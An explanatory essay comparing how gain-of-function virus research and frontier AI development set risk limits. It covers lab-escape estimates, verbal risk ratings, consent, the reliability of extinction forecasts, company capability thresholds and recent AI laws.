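Governments have more experience weighing risk against benefit in research on dangerous viruses. The H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, but it rarely spread from one person to another. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories set out to learn which genetic changes would let it spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for those changes in nature. They did this by creating viruses that spread more easily, which biologists call gain-of-function research. In early 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

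The new viruses were potential pandemic pathogens. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines these as potentially very contagious, potentially very deadly and not currently present in the human population. If one escaped, it could cause the disaster the research was meant to prevent.

*Gain-of-Function Research* recounts how scientists tried to estimate that chance. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of infections in high-security laboratories to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They thought the pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying these ranges gives between 200 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 experiments, used the same data but adjusted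 for the special precautions in his own laboratory. He concluded that an accident there would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

Fouchier was right that a laboratory with better precautions should have a lower risk than average. But doubt about his argument matters, as it did for Anthropic's August rating. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is wrong and the risk is 0.01% a year, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million a year, about 33,000 times his estimate.

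Accident records cannot settle the dispute. American laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of the reports involved infections, but nobody died or infected anyone else. Eleven cases offer only limited reassurance. If each infection had a 20% chance of spreading, there would still be about a one-in-twelve chance that none of them spread. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that SARS did spread from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

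The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. Fourteen laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals by 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in 14 laboratories would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic.

### Risks in numbers, benefits in words

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS and commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study its risks and benefits. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises the result as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a global pandemic. It then doubles the range to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year for the world.

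| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 0.01–0.1% a year | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Fouchier | His own laboratory | About 1 in 33 billion a year | Once in 33 billion |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in all US research of this kind | 0.002–0.1% a year | Once in 1,000 to 50,000 |

Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents in numbers but described the benefits in words. It could say that an experiment might improve surveillance or vaccines, but not how many lives this would save. Officials could not subtract the risks from the benefits, so they still had to compare them by judgment.

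Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, offered a test that needs less arithmetic. They took it from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. An experiment that puts lives at risk must have humanitarian benefits large enough to offset the danger, and there must be no safer way to get them. The second condition can rule out an experiment even when nobody can measure its benefits. An AI developer could likewise be asked whether a less capable or more restricted system would bring most of the same benefits.

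### How the rules came to depend on "reasonably anticipated"

When the US government resumed funding in December 2017, it adopted much the same test. Officials had to find that the benefits to society justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well. But they applied the test only to projects "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This wording mattered because projects outside it never reached the people who would have weighed their risks.

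A wider policy in 2024 kept the phrase and defined it. A result counted as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", even without high confidence. Results that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely" did not count. The government gave no number for any of these terms, so experts could disagree about whether a 1% chance was non-trivial or highly unlikely.

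The definition also does not account for severity. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a virus that could kill 50 million people. Many virologists would probably call that result highly unlikely and exempt the experiment from review, though most people would want someone to check the laboratory first. Such wording is practical because nobody can calculate the odds of a new result before doing the experiment. But a rule could require a rough range of probabilities, or set a lower probability threshold for worse outcomes, as astronomers do on the Torino Scale.

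The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that fell into one of seven categories. The replacement came in July 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes the replacement in detail.

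| Policy | Which research it singles out | What happens to that research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Officials weigh risks against benefits before funding it |
| 2024 | A wider range of work, with the same phrase defined as "non-trivial likelihood" | Institutions review it, and funding agencies also review the most dangerous kind |
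| 2025 | Seven categories that could have "significant societal consequences" | Funding stops until a new policy is ready |
| 2026 | Seven banned categories, plus any work on a pathogen that could cause serious harm | No federal money for the seven; researchers assess the risks and benefits of other work before they apply |

The banned categories include making pathogens spread more easily and recreating extinct ones such as the 1918 flu. The government no longer weighs benefits against risks for research in these categories. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, reviews any project that might fall into a banned category.

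Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but told reporters that the new policy's wording leaves so much open that it could turn out too loose or too strict. The 2025 pause had already shown the danger of being too strict. About half of the 40 projects it stopped concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports experts' warnings that the limits could leave countries less prepared for the next outbreak. If they are right, the policy could also lead to deaths, which would be harder to see than those from a laboratory accident.

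### "Low risk to the public" in early 2020

Health agencies had trouble with verbal ratings when a real pandemic began. On 22 January 2020 the British government raised its rating of the new coronavirus's risk to the population from "very low" to "low". Eight days later the country's chief medical officers raised it to "moderate". They explained that they did not think the risk to individuals had changed, but that they wanted the government to plan for all eventualities. The rating now indicated how much officials should prepare, but the public could easily have read it as their own chance of falling ill.

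The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described the "immediate health risk" to the general public as low, because most Americans were unlikely to encounter the virus at that time. This was defensible as a statement about the present, but people deciding whether to stock up, travel or visit elderly relatives needed to know the risk over the next few months. If infections double every four days, they grow about 16,000-fold in eight weeks, so a 1 in 10 million chance of infection this week could become about 1 in 600.

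CDC officials did give that warning. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who led the agency's work on respiratory diseases, said that wider spread in the country was a question of when, not if. The next day President Trump told a press conference that the risk to Americans "remains very low". His version changed "low" to "very low" and left out "immediate". A statement such as "very few people are infected today, but we expect many more within weeks" would have been harder to shorten into a reassurance. AI companies that rate the risk from their current models face the same problem, because readers may mistake the rating for a forecast about the technology.

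### The objection from consent

The first principle of the Nuremberg Code is that people must freely agree to take part in an experiment. Nobody has asked the world's population whether it would accept the risks from H5N1 research or advanced AI. The lack of consent is a serious objection to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused, even if the operation would probably lengthen their life. The objection also fits the finding that people accept much greater risks from activities they choose than from ones others impose.

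A strict duty to obtain everyone's consent, however, would forbid almost everything. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed, and one person's refusal could close every road. Societies deal with such risks through laws that apply to everyone, made by governments that people can vote out. Most pedestrians also benefit from roads. The objection about consent is therefore strongest when a small group imposes a large risk, keeps much of the gain and is accountable to nobody, which is roughly what critics say about AI companies.

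Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and company heads, who seem much less afraid of existential risk than most people, will decide for everyone. Selfishness could add to the problem. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

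The main reply is that delay imposes harms without consent as well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, launching it lengthens the average life as long as the chance x of killing everyone satisfies

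(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x < 97%. If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit is still 33%.

Few people would accept such odds. In the Australian survey, half of the respondents refused even a 1% risk, although the reward included longer lives. They may have doubted the promise, or cared about their children and humanity's survival as well as their own lifespan. Bostrom's calculation leaves out concern for humanity's survival, because it covers only the interests of people who are already alive. It also shows only that launching would be better than never launching. When Bostrom compares launch dates, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years or less, though it can be much longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

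Some delay can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about people now alive. As a rough calculation, at 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay leads to at most 62 million additional deaths, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, it is expected to save more lives than it loses. When the starting risk is 10%, safety researchers would have to remove only about a twelfth of it in that year.

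The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who devised the taxi example, is 58 and could himself gain from new medicines. Yet in *full speed ahead* he calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and writes about the danger of dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. Other people, especially those with a fatal illness, would choose differently. Jones adds that poor people may reasonably accept more risk than rich people because they have more to gain from growth. No single decision about AI can respect all these preferences. The forgone benefits therefore do not cancel the objection from consent, but they mean that a ban needs public approval too.

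Future people cannot vote, and economic models do not settle what they would want. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also makes everyone live much longer, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. However, a later generation can still build AI if people today delay it for too long, whereas no one could reverse an extinction.

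## The case for drawing the line without probabilities

A regulator who enforces a ceiling on risk, or weighs risk against benefit, needs an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Some critics think nobody can produce one for AI that is good enough to base a law on. The main alternative is to regulate what AI systems can do.

### Why estimates may be too unreliable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government owes the people it restricts reasons they can examine. A ban on openly releasing powerful models, for example, would burden companies and users, who would be entitled to such reasons. A forecaster would have to justify a probability with past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or a record of accurate forecasts about similar things. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasters have none of these.

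Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be a guide. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction by AI. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

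A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and nobody has equations that predict either.

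That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation about what an AI might do, with hardly any quantitative models.

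A good record could still show whose judgment to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records reveal almost nothing about rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If ε is the lowest figure G will give, the number of forecasts needed to show that F is better grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ under a common scoring rule. With ε at 1%, that is on the order of

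1 / 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000.

They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare events. This goes too far, because F and G answer different questions in the example, so luck in which events they get swamps the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation with the same scoring rule suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference. If those questions all concerned events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which is feasible. The experiment would still not show that someone good at estimating deaths from bee stings is also good at estimating extinction by AI.

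Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and under some scoring rules a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They accept that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

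A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they also say. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. The reply is fair, because the estimates are unreliable whether they are reassuring or alarming. Their unreliability therefore cannot decide what a government should do by default.

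A separate objection to giving AI a single probability of disaster is that the danger depends on what developers and governments do. Amodei (2026) makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". Forecasters can deal with this by attaching conditions, such as estimating the chance of a catastrophe if a company releases a given model with given safeguards. A regulator would need such an estimate anyway.

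### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. Both groups of forecasters had underestimated progress in AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
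|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid progress lay behind all four of these events, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. The forecasters also overestimated some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

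Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that anyone who gives the tournament's estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters'. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts also improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters did not beat simple formulas that assumed no change or extended existing trends.

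The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the point that matters most for policy, because a regulator cannot choose between 0.38% and 3% by checking whose forecasts have been right so far. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

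The results also raise a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to forecast AI milestones instead of extinction. Milestone forecasts are easier to check, but the ones checked here were poor. A company that schedules its safeguards around when it expects a model to become dangerous could therefore finish them too late.

### Attempts to build a theory

Researchers are trying to develop the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reviews this research and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Much of the research borrows step-by-step methods from nuclear engineering, which work for a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways it could fail. But a general-purpose AI system operates in open-ended settings, where it can fail in ways that nobody listed and that are hard to notice.

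In one adaptation, analysts trace the routes from an AI system's abilities to a harm, give each risk a band instead of a single probability, and write down their assumptions. Another uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the events that lead to it. This suits a cyberattack, because a hacker who never gets into a computer system cannot steal anything from it. Analysts can update every estimate that depends on a piece of evidence, such as a test result, when it arrives. But large Bayesian networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to give accurate probabilities for all the links.

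Laws and voluntary commitments recommend risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods are best. Their review mainly concerns people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and covers only part of the risk of losing control of AI. Misuse risk is easier to estimate because researchers can measure how much a model helps a hacker and count past attacks. Nobody has similar data on AI systems taking over, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to the kind of catastrophe that Hubinger and Christiano warned about.

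### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold avoids much of the need to estimate probabilities. A company names a capability that AI models might develop and tests new models for it. Once a model has that capability, the company has to add safeguards or stop. People whose estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of a thousand can still agree that a model able to design a new pathogen needs strong protection.

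The thresholds in the 2024 Seoul commitments mark the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The companies promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

Some thresholds are fairly exact. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Thresholds can also change what a company does. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, because it had committed to a standard it could not meet without them. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific result, and no one can point to such a result for most published estimates of the probability of extinction.

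### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Most thresholds still depend on words such as "significant", and readers disagree about what these words mean as much as they do about "unlikely". Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how much the wording can matter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February, and the company reworded the threshold in May. The new wording also appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

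| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| How much harm the weapon could do | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

The changes make the threshold harder to cross in one way and easier in another. A model that only speeds up a team's work no longer crosses it. The team must be able to use the model for the whole process, from design to release, in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, so the threshold covers more weapons.

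Anthropic (2026) said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is clearer, since evaluators can ask whether a team without the specialist could finish the job, whereas nobody had said how much help was "significant". According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift (extra help) to relevant threat actors, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. They might not have crossed the old threshold either, since it also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. But a reader told only that the models were below the new threshold would not learn that they may already give such people significant help.

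Anthropic has had even more trouble with its threshold for automated research. In February it set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it clarified that this meant doubling the progress of AI itself, not the productivity of researchers. In July it again revised the threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize". Before these changes, the company had said that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

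In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. But a threshold that counts expected doublings depends on a forecast, and avoiding forecasts was one of the main reasons to use capability thresholds.

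The policy attaches several duties to a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. It also does not specify what happens when the company has crossed the threshold but none of its existing models has.

Probability words appear in the safety standards too. For novel weapons, Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that their models would not make a catastrophic attack "significantly more likely". It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate.

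### How reviewers scored the companies

Other companies' policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored 54%.

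Defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, was among the weakest areas. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%. Several companies described how bad an outcome would have to be, but none said what probability of it would be too high.

| Company | Harm that its policy aims to prevent | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None given |
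| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from misuse | None given |
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | None given |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | None given |

Stelling and colleagues also object to thresholds such as "meaningful uplift", because most companies do not specify how much uplift is meaningful. Two evaluators could follow the rules, see the same test results, and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. This vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. The safeguards are just as hard to check, because no company had set a measurable target for them, such as a limit on how often users may get past a model's refusals.

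A precise threshold doesn't protect people if the company can delete it. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft policy. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded them on hacking tests. xAI left the thresholds out of the final policy, which it published in August.

The reviewers who gave these scores work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that developed the standard they used, and that standard calls for a risk tolerance expressed as probability and severity. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can estimate that probability would not mark a company down for leaving it out. The scores also measure what companies promise in these documents, not what they do, and Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy. But the complaint about undefined words holds even for someone who rejects probabilities, because a capability threshold is only useful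 if people can tell when a model has crossed it.

### How laws word the limit

Legislators have mostly combined a verbal qualifier for the probability with a number for the harm, or with no number at all.

| Text | Qualifier | Number attached | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | "Intolerable" | None | Each company, with input from governments where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | "Foreseeable and material" risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The company sets its thresholds, and the state can seek fines |
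| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | "Unreasonable" risk | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | The company at first, then a court if the state sued |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "Acceptable" risk | None | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

None of them gives a probability. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because developers write the frameworks themselves, the fines give them a reason to write loose ones.

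The numbers for harm look exact, but a developer cannot use them to decide what to do about a 1-in-10,000 chance of 60 deaths. They also give "catastrophic" a much wider meaning than some companies do. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's legal definition in a separate document. A company could therefore truthfully report a low catastrophic risk in its own sense and a higher one in the legal sense.

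The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act went further than California's SB 53 and would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

"Unreasonable" is a vague word, but American courts have long used it in negligence cases, and they can give it a firmer meaning one case at a time. In a well-known 1947 opinion, for example, the judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. But courts usually rule after an accident has happened, which is too late if the accident kills everyone.

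The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to linking the different kinds of limit. A company must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk. It must leave a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, but requires it to justify the choice.

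Bills before the US Congress would give the government more of the decision. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator with these powers would still have to decide how likely a disaster must be before it blocks a model.

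### The probability behind a capability threshold

People who favour explicit limits reply that a capability threshold implies a judgment about probability even if nobody writes it down. A company that allows a model just below the threshold accepts whatever risk that model poses. Stelling and colleagues say that companies without a stated risk tolerance set one implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that outsiders then find it hard to question that tolerance or notice when it loosens.

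Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that ten teams try to make a biological weapon each year, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1% a year.

Suppose also that a company adds safeguards only when a model doubles a team's chance. A model just below that threshold could raise the yearly risk to about 2%. If the company moves the threshold to a tenfold increase, it will accept

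1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 ≈ 9.6% a year.

Neither version of the threshold mentions a probability, but the change raises the tolerated risk almost fivefold. It is impossible to work out whether Anthropic's new wording had any such effect, because the company has not published the figures behind either version.

The remedy, which Koessler, Campos and their colleagues propose, is to start from a limit on the risk and work back to a capability. One of the two leading methods that Jackson and colleagues compare uses a Bayesian network for this. In the example, a limit of 2% a year means that each team may have at most a 0.2% chance of success, so the threshold belongs where a model doubles a team's chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. Nobody could measure that change directly, since it would take thousands of attempts to build a weapon. Evaluators would have to test separate steps, such as whether a team can plan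 a difficult experiment, and estimate how much each step matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this only moves the guesswork to the calculation's inputs, and they would be partly right. If 100 teams were trying instead of ten, the risk would be about 9.5% a year even without AI, and no capability threshold could bring it down to 2%. But intelligence agencies may know something about the number of teams, and laboratories can test some of the steps, so people can debate and correct each guess separately. If a company published such a calculation, it could move its threshold when the evidence changed without changing its risk limit. Without the calculation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that rewords a threshold has changed its mind about the danger or decided to accept more of it.
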